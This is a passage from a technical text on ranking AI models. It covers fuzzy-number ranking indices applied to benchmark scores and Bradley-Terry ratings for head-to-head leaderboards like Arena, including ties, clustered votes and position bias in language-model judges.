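A fuzzy number describes an imprecise quantity, such as "about 74%", without giving the chance of each value. Its membership function μ(x) assigns each value x a degree of possibility between 0 (ruled out) and 1 (fully possible). A ranking index puts a set of fuzzy numbers in order. In *Reasonable properties for the ordering of fuzzy quantities. I*, Wang and Kerre (2001) classified more than 35 ordering methods, which often disagree.

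Most applications use triangles. A triangle has a lowest value l, a most plausible value m and a highest value u. dos Santos Filho (2025), in *Regular Orders for Triangular Fuzzy Numbers and the Weak Law of Trichotomy*, gives the membership function as

μ(x) = (x − l) / (m − l) for x between l and m

μ(x) = (u − x) / (u − m) for x between m and u

and zero elsewhere. To apply this to a leaderboard, an evaluator can put the peak at a model's score and the two corners at the ends of its 95% confidence interval. Model A becomes the triangle (69.7, 74, 78.3).

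The newcomer F is a good test case because its score is so uncertain. Suppose F, which had solved 28 of 40 tasks, attempts ten more and solves them all. It now scores 76% on 50 tasks, with a standard error of 6.0 points. Its score and the ends of its interval form the triangle (64.2, 76, 87.8), which is almost three times as wide as A's.

### Possibility and probability

The possibility of a statement is the highest membership degree among the values that would make it true. The statement "A's true score is 72% or less" has a possibility of 0.53, because μ is highest at 72 within that range. The opposite statement, "A's true score is above 72%", has a possibility of 1, because its range includes the peak at 74. The two possibilities add up to 1.53, whereas the probabilities of opposite statements must add up to 1. A normal curve centred on A's score would give the two statements probabilities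 of about 18% and 82%.

Possibility alone is weak support for a statement, because the opposite can also be highly possible. Possibility theory therefore adds a second measure, necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite. A necessity near 1 means the opposite is almost impossible. The necessity that A's true score is above 72% is 0.47.

### Centroids and averages

The centroid index is the horizontal position of the membership function's centre of gravity. Yatsalo, Korobov and colleagues (2021), in *Fuzzy extensions of PROMETHEE*, give the formula

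centroid = ∫ x μ(x) dx / ∫ μ(x) dx

which for a triangle is (l + m + u) / 3. They also describe a second index by Yager, the integral of means. It uses cuts, where the cut at level h is the range of values with a possibility of at least h. If that range runs from L(h) to U(h), the index averages the midpoints of all the cuts:

integral of means = ∫₀¹ (L(h) + U(h)) / 2 dh

For a triangle, this is (l + 2m + u) / 4, which gives the peak m half of the weight instead of a third.

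The ordinary confidence interval is symmetric around the score, so both indices equal the score, 76 for F and 74 for A. F ranks first, as in a plain sort, and the width of its triangle has no effect.

The indices differ when triangles are lopsided. Suppose an expert grades one model as "most likely 70, at least 60, perhaps as high as 95" and another as "most likely 74, between 70 and 78". The first model ranks higher by centroid, at 75 to 74, but lower by integral of means, at 73.75 to 74.

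Some confidence intervals are lopsided too. The Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, gives F a range of 62.6 to 85.7 and A a range of 69.5 to 78.1. With these endpoints as corners, F's centroid lead shrinks from 2 points to 0.9, although neither model's answers have changed.

### The Liou-Wang index

Liou and Wang's index, which Prasad lists as a total integral value with an indicator of optimism, lets the user decide how much the upper side of a fuzzy number should count. With an optimism setting α between 0 and 1,

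value = α × ∫₀¹ U(h) dh + (1 − α) × ∫₀¹ L(h) dh

For a triangle, the first integral is (m + u) / 2 and the second is (l + m) / 2. At α = 0.5 the index equals the integral of means. For F and A it gives

F: 70.1 + 11.8α

A: 71.85 + 4.3α

The two are equal when 7.5α = 1.75, so α is about 0.23. Above that setting F ranks first, and below it A does.

| Index | F | A | B | C | D | E | Place of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
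| Centroid or integral of means | 76.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 1 |
| Liou-Wang, α = 1 | 81.9 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 73.2 | 68.3 | 60.4 | 1 |
| Liou-Wang, α = 0 | 70.1 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 55.6 | 2 |
| Lower limit | 64.2 | 69.7 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 53.2 | 4 |

Ranking by the lower limit puts F below A, B and C. Even the most pessimistic Liou-Wang setting is less pessimistic than this, because it averages the lower side of the triangle instead of using only the lower limit.

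The setting α expresses a buyer's attitude to risk and contains no information about F or A. For symmetric triangles, the index is the score plus (α − 0.5) times the half-width of the interval. A buyer who would give up 2 points of measured score to reduce the margin from 11.8 points to 4.3 therefore has a setting below 0.23 and should choose A. A hospital that can't easily reverse its choice might reasonably accept that tradeoff, while a researcher who can switch models the next day probably would not.

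The figure of 0.23 also depends on the arbitrary choice to place the corners at the ends of a 95% interval, which the theory doesn't require. With 90% intervals the order reverses at 0.18, and with 99% intervals at 0.30. If the corners are one standard error from the score, F ranks first at every setting. A buyer with an attitude of 0.25 would therefore choose F or A depending on the confidence level.

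If F attempted all 400 tasks and still scored 76%, the problem would disappear, because F's interval would be slightly narrower than A's and F would rank first at every setting.

### Possibility and necessity of dominance

Other indices compare fuzzy numbers in pairs instead of reducing each to a single value. Dubois and Prade proposed a set of these in *Ranking fuzzy numbers in the setting of possibility theory*, and showed that four indices are generally enough to describe where two fuzzy numbers lie relative to each other. The possibility that A is at least as good as F is

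Poss(A ≥ F) = the largest value of min( μ_A(x), μ_F(y) ) over all x ≥ y

To find it, look for a pair of true scores that would put A level with F or ahead, and take the pair whose less plausible member is as plausible as can be. For two triangles with A's peak below F's, the answer is the height at which A's right side crosses F's left side:

Poss(A ≥ F) = (u_A − l_F) / ( (u_A − m_A) + (m_F − l_F) )

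The possibility that A is at least as good as F is 14.1 / 16.1, or 0.88. The necessity that F is strictly better than A is 1 minus this possibility, or 0.12. Of the other two indices, one compares the upper sides of the two triangles and the other compares the lower sides.

| Index | Sides compared | F over A | A over F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility of dominance | First model's upper, second's lower | 1.00 | 0.88 |
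| Possibility of strict dominance | Both upper | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Necessity of dominance | Both lower | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Necessity of strict dominance | First model's lower, second's upper | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The second row strongly favours F and the third favours A, so the four indices reproduce the split between optimists and pessimists without the user having to choose a setting. They describe the models more informatively than a centroid does, because they show that F has the better best case and A has the better worst case. But a leaderboard operator who needs a single order still has to choose which row to use.

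The necessity of strict dominance reaches 1 only when two triangles don't overlap. As a test, it is therefore equivalent to the overlap rule and has the same weakness. A paired test easily distinguishes A from D, but the necessity that A is better is only about 0.9.

### Degrees of confidence in each rank

*Fuzzy Rank Acceptability Analysis* (2018), by Yatsalo and Martinez, extends pairwise comparison to whole rankings by attaching a degree of confidence to every rank a fuzzy number could hold. The starting point is a fuzzy preference relation, which gives a degree to "F is better than A". In one such relation, due to Yuan, the degrees for the two directions add up to 1. Yatsalo and colleagues compute it from the fuzzy difference between the two numbers, with cuts from L(h) to U(h):

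degree = (total of the positive parts of L(h) and U(h)) / (total of |L(h)| and |U(h)|)

with both totals taken over all levels h. The difference between F and A is the triangle (−14.1, 2, 18.1), and the degree to which F is better is 0.62. By the same method F is better than B to degree 0.73, and A is better than B to degree 0.72.

Fuzzy logic usually takes the smaller degree for "and" and the larger for "or". F ranks first if it is better than A and better than B, so the confidence is the smaller of 0.62 and 0.73. F ranks second if A is better than F and F is better than B, or if B is better than F and F is better than A. The first combination has degree 0.38 and the second 0.27, so the confidence is 0.38. On a shortlist of F, A and B, these rules give:

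| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| A | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The table resembles the bootstrap rank shares, but each of its rows adds up to more than 1. The table as a whole can't be read as probabilities, because taking the smaller of two degrees ignores how often both conditions hold together. The 0.62 is close to the 62% probability that a normal calculation with a flat prior gives for F being better than A. But if F had ten rivals and were better than each to degree 0.62, its confidence of being first would still be 0.62, although its chance of beating all ten could be far lower.

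### How far the indices agree

Brunelli and Mezei (2013), in *How different are ranking methods for fuzzy numbers?*, used simulation to find out how likely different methods are to produce the same ranking. They found that some methods are very similar and others are outliers. *A companion to "How different are ranking methods for fuzzy numbers?"* compares 14 methods on 1,000 random trapezoids (fuzzy numbers with a flat top) between 0 and 1. It includes a scatter plot for each of the 91 pairs of methods but no correlation coefficients.

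A method by Yager and one by Nakamura agreed so well that Brunelli and Mezei conjectured that they were equivalent. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2017) proved in *Ranking methods for fuzzy numbers* that the two methods rank all fuzzy numbers identically. There are therefore fewer distinct ranking methods than published indices.

Close agreement between the indices in this simulation would be weak evidence that they agree on a leaderboard. Random trapezoids spread over the whole scale are often far apart, and any sensible index will order most of them the same way. Leading AI models tend to be a few points apart, with intervals of different widths, and the choice of index matters most in such cases. For triangles built from ordinary confidence intervals, the centroid and the integral of means agree perfectly. The lower limit also keeps A to E in the same order, but it moves F from first to fourth.

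### Properties of a reasonable order

Wang and Kerre tried to reduce the number of candidate indices by listing properties that any reasonable ordering should have. As dos Santos Filho restates them, a fuzzy number must be at least as good as itself, and two numbers that are each at least as good as the other must count as equivalent. The order must be transitive, so if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Adding the same fuzzy number to two numbers, or multiplying both by the same non-negative constant, must preserve their order. If every possible value of one number lies below every possible value of another, the first must rank lower.

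Ranking by centroid can break the rule that adding the same grade to two models should not change their order. Suppose one expert grades model X as the triangle (60, 60, 90) and model Y as exactly 69. The centroids are 70 and 69, so X leads. A second expert then gives both models the same vague grade, "anything from 0 to 60". After adding the grades, the centroid of X is 98 and that of Y is 99, so Y leads. The integral of means and the Liou-Wang index add up exactly, so they cannot reverse the order in this way. The centroid cannot do so either when all the grades are triangles, but the second expert's grade is flat.

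Possibility of dominance can break transitivity if the analyst turns it into a yes-or-no rule. Suppose one model counts as at least as good as another whenever the possibility is 0.4 or more. Then D is at least as good as C (about 0.45) and C is at least as good as A (0.66), but D is not at least as good as A (about 0.1). In *Reasonable properties for the ordering of fuzzy quantities. II* (2001), Wang and Kerre examined pairwise methods like this one, especially whether they can rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X.

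The order of two models should also not depend on which other models are in the list. Methods that compare each fuzzy number with a reference built from the whole list can violate this requirement. One such method draws a rising line and a falling line between the lowest and highest possible values in the list, then scores each triangle by where its sides cross those lines. Among models A to F, it ranks F ahead of A, 0.62 to 0.59. Adding a model that scores 20% on the 400 tasks stretches the lines and puts A ahead, 0.790 to 0.788.

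Whole decision procedures can also misrank options. Yatsalo and colleagues studied fuzzy versions of PROMETHEE, a method for ranking options on several criteria. They proved that every version they built can rank an option below another that is no better on any criterion, and they proposed an extra requirement to prevent this.

These properties rule out some indices but do not determine F's rank. For triangular fuzzy numbers, the centroid, the lower limit and the Liou-Wang index at any setting all satisfy the six properties that dos Santos Filho lists. F can still rank first, second or fourth, depending on which index is used.

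### Recent work on fuzzy orders

In recent mathematical work, dos Santos Filho derives orders on triangles from the conditions they must meet. An order must respect addition and scaling, and must rank one triangle at least as high as another if its three corner values are all at least as high. Every difference that is not perfectly symmetric around zero must also count as either positive or negative. If the peaks are compared first, only two orders meet all these conditions. Both rank by the peak, then by l + u. One breaks any remaining tie in favour of the higher upper corner, and the other in favour of the higher lower corner.

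On a leaderboard, both orders sort models by score and use uncertainty only to break ties, which they do in opposite ways. If F and another model both scored 76%, the other on 400 tasks, the first order would rank F higher because its upper limit is higher, and the second would rank the other model higher.

Kou and Xie (2026), in *A Natural Fuzzy Order on Fuzzy Numbers*, compare fuzzy numbers by degree instead of ranking them in a single list. They argue that reducing each fuzzy number to one value produces a complete ranking but discards information about spread and shape, while the pairwise relations that Wang and Kerre discussed do not meet the full definition of a fuzzy order. Their order assigns a degree to the statement "A is no better than F" by checking, at every score, how consistent the left and right sides of the two triangles are with it.

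The result depends on which version of fuzzy "and" the analyst adopts. Xie (2026), in *Completeness of the Fuzzy Order on Fuzzy Numbers*, sets out three standard versions. With the Łukasiewicz version, "A is no better than F" holds to degree 0.53 and the reverse to degree 0.19, which is a mild preference for F. With either of the other two, both degrees are zero, so the models are not comparable. Either (the preference or the lack of comparability) follows from the analyst's choice of logical convention rather than from the models' performance, though calling them not comparable is defensible with 50 tasks.

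### Fuzzy judgments in evaluating language models

Fuzzy numbers have a more natural role where the raw material is a judgment. He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, used them to help a language model act as a judge. The analytic hierarchy process, or AHP, breaks a decision into criteria and derives their weights from pairwise comparisons. The judge rates how much more important one criterion is than another on a scale from 1 to 9. In the fuzzy version each rating becomes a triangle, and the judge also states a confidence γ between 0 and 1 that narrows it:

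new l = l + (m − l) × γ

new u = u − (u − m) × γ

Suppose the judge rates correctness 3 times as important as clarity, and the starting triangle is (2, 3, 4). A confidence of 0.8 shrinks the triangle to (2.8, 3, 3.2). The method then takes the geometric mean of each criterion's triangles, divides it by the sum of the peaks, replaces each result with its centroid, and rescales these weights to add up to 1.

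In this two-criterion example, ordinary AHP gives correctness a weight of 75%. The fuzzy version gives 75.0% at a confidence of 0.8 and 74.3% at a confidence of zero. The final step replaces every triangle with its centroid, so most of the uncertainty is lost before it can affect the result. The difference between the two methods could be greater with larger ratings, wider triangles or more criteria.

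He and colleagues tested the method on JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of responses with a known better answer. Four judge models scored the responses directly, with ordinary AHP and with fuzzy AHP, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Both AHP versions used the same comparisons, so any difference between them comes from the fuzzy step. These are four of the eight settings, with accuracy in per cent:

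| Judge | Scale | Direct | Ordinary AHP | Fuzzy AHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1–5 | 71.8 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1–10 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1–10 | 82.7 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1–5 | 85.7 | 83.6 | 86.2 |

For the two gpt-oss judges, splitting the decision into criteria brought most of the gain, and the fuzzy step added one percentage point or less. For gpt-oss-20b, that was six more correct verdicts out of 620. That gain would be significant in a paired test only if the fuzzy version had lost none of the verdicts that ordinary AHP got right. If it gained seven and lost one, the p-value would be 0.07. The Qwen judges gained more from the fuzzy step, but only because ordinary AHP had made them worse than they were with direct scoring. On the 1–10 scale, Qwen3.5-35B did best with direct scoring, at 87.4%.

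Combining direct scores with AHP scores gave the highest accuracy in seven of the eight settings, so the structured judgments probably add information. The evidence that fuzziness adds more is weaker. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the judge's stated confidence can be trusted. Checking that would require knowing how often the judge is right when it reports a confidence of 0.8. The experiment also tests only the choice between two responses, not whether fuzzy AHP would rank a set of AI models correctly.

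### Is a triangle the right picture of a score?

The case for fuzzy numbers is strongest when an expert says that a model's legal advice is "fairly good, perhaps 70, certainly not below 60". Those numbers don't come from sampling, so they have no standard error, and there is no repeated experiment in which to measure coverage. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026) lists imprecise concepts, soft thresholds and human judgments as the typical uses of fuzzy sets. A triangular fuzzy number records what the expert said without inventing a probability distribution, and the Liou-Wang setting makes the buyer's attitude to risk explicit.

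A benchmark score, by contrast, comes from counting right answers on a sample of tasks, and the triangle doesn't record which tasks those were. The triangles for A and D would be the same whether the two models tended to fail on the same tasks or on different ones. Subtracting D's triangle from A's gives (−0.9, 8, 16.9), which allows for D being better. The paired interval for the same difference runs from 3.5 to 12.5, entirely above zero.

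The indices also provide no error rate for the ranking. None guarantees that the model it ranks first will be the true best, or within some distance of it, in 95% of evaluations. The triangle doesn't keep the guarantee of the 95% interval used to build it either, because it rules out every value outside that interval.

Defenders of the approach have answers to both objections. They attribute the pairing problem to careless arithmetic. Yatsalo and colleagues point out that standard fuzzy subtraction gives (1, 2, 3) − (1, 2, 3) = (−2, 0, 2), though a quantity minus itself must be zero. They call this the overestimation problem and correct it with transformation methods, which use the same value of a shared input everywhere it appears in a formula. Korobov's *Ranking of Independent and Dependent Fuzzy Numbers and Intransitivity in Fuzzy MCDA* shows with a case study and simulations that accounting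 for such dependence changes rankings. But these methods need a formula that contains the shared input. Two triangular fuzzy numbers built from average scores have no such formula, because the dependence is in the task-by-task results.

An evaluator who has those results can build the fuzzy number from the paired difference instead. It is also possible to restore coverage by stacking confidence intervals of every level, so that the cut at level h is the 100 × (1 − h)% interval. All values with a possibility of at least 0.05 then form the 95% interval, and the fuzzy number has an exact statistical meaning. (Applied to the separate scores of F and A, this construction moves the Liou-Wang reversal from 0.23 to about 0.17.)

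With both repairs, the possibility that D is at least as good as A becomes 0.0005. This is exactly the p-value of the paired test, so the fuzzy calculation gives the same result with more steps. For benchmark scores, an evaluator can use the paired test directly and let the buyer decide how much risk to accept. Fuzzy indices are still useful for grades that don't come from sampling, provided the operator publishes the index and its setting with the ranking.

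## Bradley-Terry ratings from head-to-head votes

Many open-ended questions have no answer key, so some leaderboards ask people which of two answers they prefer. On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor picks one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A model's share of wins depends on which opponents it met, so ranking models by that share would be unfair. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the opponents by giving every AI model a strength and estimating all the strengths together from the record of which model beat which.

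### From votes to ratings

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, write the chance that model i beats model j as

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_i − ξ_j))

where ξ is a model's strength. This is the formula NIST uses for a model's ability and a task's difficulty, with an opponent in place of the task.

For any set of strengths, the formula gives a probability for every vote. The logarithm of the likelihood adds these up:

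log L = sum over all votes of log P(winner beats loser)

The fit consists of the strengths that make this sum as large as possible. Setting its derivative for each strength to zero gives one condition per model:

Σ_j n_ij × P(i beats j) = W_i

where n_ij is the number of votes between i and j, and W_i is the number of votes that i won. The fitted strengths therefore predict exactly as many wins for each model as it actually had. For this to work, a chain of contests must connect all the models. A model that never lost would also get an infinite strength, and Arena can prevent this by adding a penalty on large strengths.

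Each of the 400 tasks in the five-model example can be treated as a contest between two models. A model wins if it solves the task and the other doesn't, and tasks that both solve or both fail don't count for that pair. A beats B by 43 to 35 and D by 59 to 27, and all ten pairs together produce 888 contests. A wins 229 of its contests, B 210, C 201, D 156 and E 92. A's fitted Bradley-Terry rating is 0.21 units above B's and 1.52 above E's.

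Leaderboards convert strengths to a scale borrowed from chess:

rating = 1000 + 400 × ξ / ln 10

One unit of strength is about 174 points, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Setting E's rating at 1000 gives ratings of 1126 for D, 1209 for C, 1226 for B and 1264 for A.

### How little ten points mean

A 10-point lead gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−10/400)), or 51.4%. Over n direct votes between two such models, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.5 / √n. An observed lead of this size becomes statistically significant at the 5% level when 1.96 × 0.5 / √n falls to 0.0144, the win rate's margin above 50%, which takes about 4,600 votes. With that many votes, a test would detect a true 10-point lead only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 9,500 direct votes.

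Votes against other opponents also help, because two models can be compared through the opponents they share. If a model has n votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are well known, the 95% interval for its rating is about ±680 / √n points.

Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models by 22 November. Four days earlier, these were the top ten on Arena's main text leaderboard:

| Place | Model | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
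|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3 to 10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3 to 11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3 to 14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3 to 14 |
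| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4 to 20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4 to 21 |

The 29-point gap between first and tenth place corresponds to a 54% win rate for the first-place model. By 22 November, Carbon's lead over Argon had grown from 4 points to 7, which still corresponds to a win rate of only 51%. Two new entries, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2, had joined the top ten and pushed out Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, although neither of those two had lost points.

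The published intervals appear to cover one model at a time. For Carbon's 4,273 votes, the formula above gives ±10.4 points, close to the ±10 that Arena shows. Chiang and colleagues point out that a ranking technically needs intervals that hold for all models at once. Their joint intervals come from a chi-squared region, and for 50 models they would extend about 8.1 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. This is wider than necessary, because dividing the error rate equally among the 50 models gives the same guarantee with 3.3 standard errors.

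### Ratings need a reference point

Adding 50 points to every rating changes no win probability, so the votes determine only the differences between ratings. The analyst has to fix the level by convention. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero, while *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strengths average zero.

The convention changes the error bars but not the order. These are the half-widths of the 95% intervals for the five models, in points. For now they are calculated as if the 888 contests were independent, which makes them too narrow.

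| Model | Rating | E fixed | Average fixed | A fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1264 | 52 | 32 | 0 |
| B | 1226 | 51 | 31 | 50 |
| C | 1209 | 51 | 31 | 50 |
| D | 1126 | 49 | 30 | 50 |
| E | 1000 | 0 | 33 | 52 |

Holding one model's rating fixed gives it an error of zero and passes its uncertainty to all the other ratings. Whether two intervals overlap can depend on what is held fixed. For example, C leads D by 84 points. Their intervals overlap when E is fixed, because the half-widths add up to 100, but not when the average is fixed, because they then add up to only 61.

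The error of the difference between two ratings is the same under every convention. As with paired scores, it combines the two models' variances with their covariance, which measures how far their errors move together. For C and D, the half-width is 48 points in all three columns, because changing the reference changes the covariance by enough to cancel the changes in the variances. Readers can't compute this error from a leaderboard that publishes only a margin for each model, because they also need the covariances. On a board with hundreds of models and a fixed average, the covariances are usually small, and treating the ratings as independent does little harm. If the operator fixed one thinly tested model instead, the error in that model's rating would widen every other model's interval.

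### Three sources of intervals

The curvature of the likelihood gives the simplest intervals. If the log-likelihood falls steeply as the strengths move away from their best values, the votes pin them down well. The covariance matrix is the inverse of

H = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where the sum runs over votes, p is the fitted win probability, and x is a list of zeros with +1 for one of the two models and −1 for the other. This is valid if the Bradley-Terry formula is right and the votes are independent.

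The sandwich formula replaces the assumed variance of each vote with the error actually observed:

covariance = H⁻¹ V H⁻¹, with V = Σ (y − p)² x xᵀ

where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In large samples it remains valid even if no set of strengths reproduces the true win rates. It then describes the error around the best-fitting strengths, although those may be a poor summary of who beats whom.

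The bootstrap refits all the ratings on each resample of the votes. In large samples it should agree closely with the sandwich formula, but it takes far more computation.

Arena first used online Elo ratings, which update after every vote and give recent votes more weight. In December 2023, LMSYS, the research group that founded the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was switching to Bradley-Terry for its more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. Chiang and colleagues then compared two ways of computing the intervals, the bootstrap and the sandwich formula, and chose the sandwich, whose intervals were smaller in large samples. The public code still used the bootstrap until LMArena, as the company was then called, released a replacement, Arena-Rank. Arena-Rank computes intervals from a formula, runs more than 30 times faster than the old code, and reweights the votes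 so that models with few contests are treated fairly.

In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, the confidence intervals for single ratings contained the true strengths about as often as their stated confidence level, regardless of how many models were ranked. But the simulated votes were independent and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Real votes can depart from the formula in several ways.

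### Ties

About 24% of the votes on Arena's leading models are ties or "both bad" verdicts, judging by how many fewer votes appear in a version of the leaderboard that excludes ties. The basic Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so Arena usually counts each one as half a win for both models.

Counting ties as half-wins pulls every win rate towards 50%, which compresses the ratings. Suppose one model wins 46% of its votes against another, loses 30% and ties 24%. With ties counted as half-wins, its win rate is 58% and it leads by 56 points. With ties dropped, its win rate is 61% and it leads by 74. The effect is much larger in the five-model example, where A and D get the same result on 314 of the 400 tasks. Based only on their direct contests, A leads D by 136 points if those tasks are dropped and by 28 if they count as half-wins. Ratings from leaderboards that treat ties differently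 are therefore not comparable.

Dropping ties matters much less for ranks. When two models are evenly matched and a share t of their votes are ties, dropping those ties multiplies both the rating gap and its standard error by 1 / (1 − t), so the evidence for their order stays the same. On the Arena board without ties, Carbon's margin of error grows from ±10 to ±13 and the gap between first and tenth place grows from 29 points to 36, but nine of the top ten models are the same.

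Ties are another reason to use the sandwich formula. When two equal models tie, the half-win matches the expected 50%, so it adds no error in the sandwich formula. The curvature formula gives it the same variance as a coin toss. With 24% ties, curvature intervals would be about 15% too wide.

Other methods give ties a probability of their own. With π = e^ξ, the Rao-Kupper model is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + ν π_j)

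The parameter ν is at least 1, and whatever probability the two possible wins leave over goes to a tie. The idea is that a judge can't tell two answers apart when the difference between them falls below a threshold. The Davidson model instead gives ties a term in the denominator:

P(tie) = ν √(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν √(π_i π_j))

In both formulas, ties are most common between equally strong models. For such models to tie 24% of the time, ν would have to be about 1.63 in the first formula and 0.63 in the second.

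Ameli and colleagues found that both models missed the tie rates in Arena's data by more than 10%. A single ν forces every evenly matched pair to tie equally often, although two models that write nearly identical answers should tie more than two with contrasting styles. Their factored tie model gives each pair its own value, ν_ij = e^(η_ij), built from a few numbers per model:

η_ij = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i

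Here g_i holds the fitted numbers for model i, and φ_i is a list of constants chosen in advance. Adding the two models' contributions avoids fitting thousands of separate tie parameters. This reduced the error on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount. Predicting ties more accurately does not by itself improve the ranking, and there is little reason to object to the half-win rule if a reader needs only the order.

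### Preferences that go in circles

Bradley-Terry gives each model a single strength, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. People's preferences can violate this. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60% and C beats A in 60%. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the fit gives all three models the same rating and wrongly predicts 50% for every pair.

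If A and B meet three times as often as the other pairs, A's rating rises to about 20 points above C's and 40 above B's. A now ranks first only because it has met B, which it tends to beat, more often. More votes in the same proportions would narrow the intervals around these ratings but would not make the order more meaningful.

Arena collects more votes on close contests. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide each vote's weight by the probability that Arena would choose that pair, so that all pairs count equally in the ratings. This makes clear what the ratings estimate, but if voters prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can agree with all three results.

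*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) avoids the assumption by ranking models on their average win rate against all the others. This needs votes on every pair of models, and 427 models form 90,951 pairs.

### Votes that are not independent

The intervals in the five-model table are too narrow because the 888 contests come from only 400 tasks. If only model A solves a task, it gets four wins from that one success, and the fit treats them as four separate pieces of evidence.

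The remedy is to add up each task's contributions before squaring them in V, or to resample whole tasks in the bootstrap. The margin on A's 37-point lead over B then grows from about ±50 points to ±80, and the evidence for the lead becomes as weak as in the paired test. Without this change, C's lead over D has a p-value of 0.0007 and would remain significant after Holm's correction for all ten pairs, whereas the paired test's p-value of 0.031 did not. For M similar models that all attempt the same tasks, the uncorrected standard error is too small by a factor of roughly √(M/2), or about 3 for 20 models. The ordinary sandwich formula and a bootstrap over single votes have the same flaw as the curvature formula.

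Leaderboards that have language models judge answers to a fixed set of prompts face this problem. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated such a leaderboard, with five judges comparing the same pair of answers to each prompt. Intervals computed as if the judgments were independent contained the true win probabilities 83 to 84% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Clustering by prompt raised this to 94 to 95%.

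On Arena the prompts differ, but one person can vote many times. Early in 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each. If a user consistently favours one style of answer, that user's votes carry less information than the same number from different people. A similar French site publishes its data without user identifiers, so outside researchers can't correct for this in its votes.

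### Judges that prefer the first answer

People on these sites show little preference for either side of the screen. On the French site, the model shown as "A" won 49.94% of the decisive votes. Language models acting as judges can be far more biased by position. Liu and colleagues showed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B the same pairs of answers in both orders, and it chose the first answer in more than 99% of judgments.

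Evaluators often show each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of going first, but it also makes the judge look less able to tell good answers from bad. Suppose a judge picks the first answer 90% of the time when two answers are equally good. Now suppose the judge sees a pair in which one answer is slightly better, so that an unbiased judge would choose it 62% of the time. The biased judge chooses the better answer 94% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, for an average of 55%.

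Liu and colleagues show that, for answers of similar quality, leaving position out multiplies a judge's apparent sensitivity to quality by

1 − D²

where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equal answers than the second. For the judge above, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its apparent sensitivity is 36% of the true value. In real data from 15 judges, the predicted and observed reductions had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

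With a single judge and balanced orders, this mostly shrinks the gaps between models. It does more damage when an evaluator combines several judges and gives less weight to those that seem insensitive, because a judge may have a strong position bias and still recognise quality well. Their method, OSCAR, fits these quantities together:

log-odds that the first answer wins = γ_k (s_a − s_b) + position + length + family

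Here γ_k is the sensitivity of judge k, and s_a and s_b are the strengths of the models whose answers appear first and second. The last three terms capture the judge's preferences for a position, for longer or shorter answers, and for models from its own family.

On four existing datasets with 65,208 judgments, including position reduced the error in predicting new judgments by 14 to 23%. On three of the datasets, it also changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivities. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts, the leader changed from claude-v1 to GPT-4, which matches a ranking from 1,689 human votes. This is weak evidence that the rankings improved, because only two adjacent models out of six swapped places. In simulations with 10,000 judgments, OSCAR ranked the true best model first in 96 of 100 runs, while a version that adjusted only for length did so in 12. Because the simulated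 judges followed OSCAR's own formula, this result is better evidence of how much the biases can matter than of how well OSCAR handles real judges.

Collecting more judgments does not compensate for omitting the biases from the model. In the same simulations, clustered intervals from a fit that omitted the biases contained the true win probabilities 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000, as the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

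Some biases can't be separated from quality. If every judge and every candidate belongs to one of two model families, bias toward the judge's own family can produce exactly the same votes as a real difference in quality. Adding a judge from a third family makes it possible to tell the two apart.

### Strength that depends on the prompt

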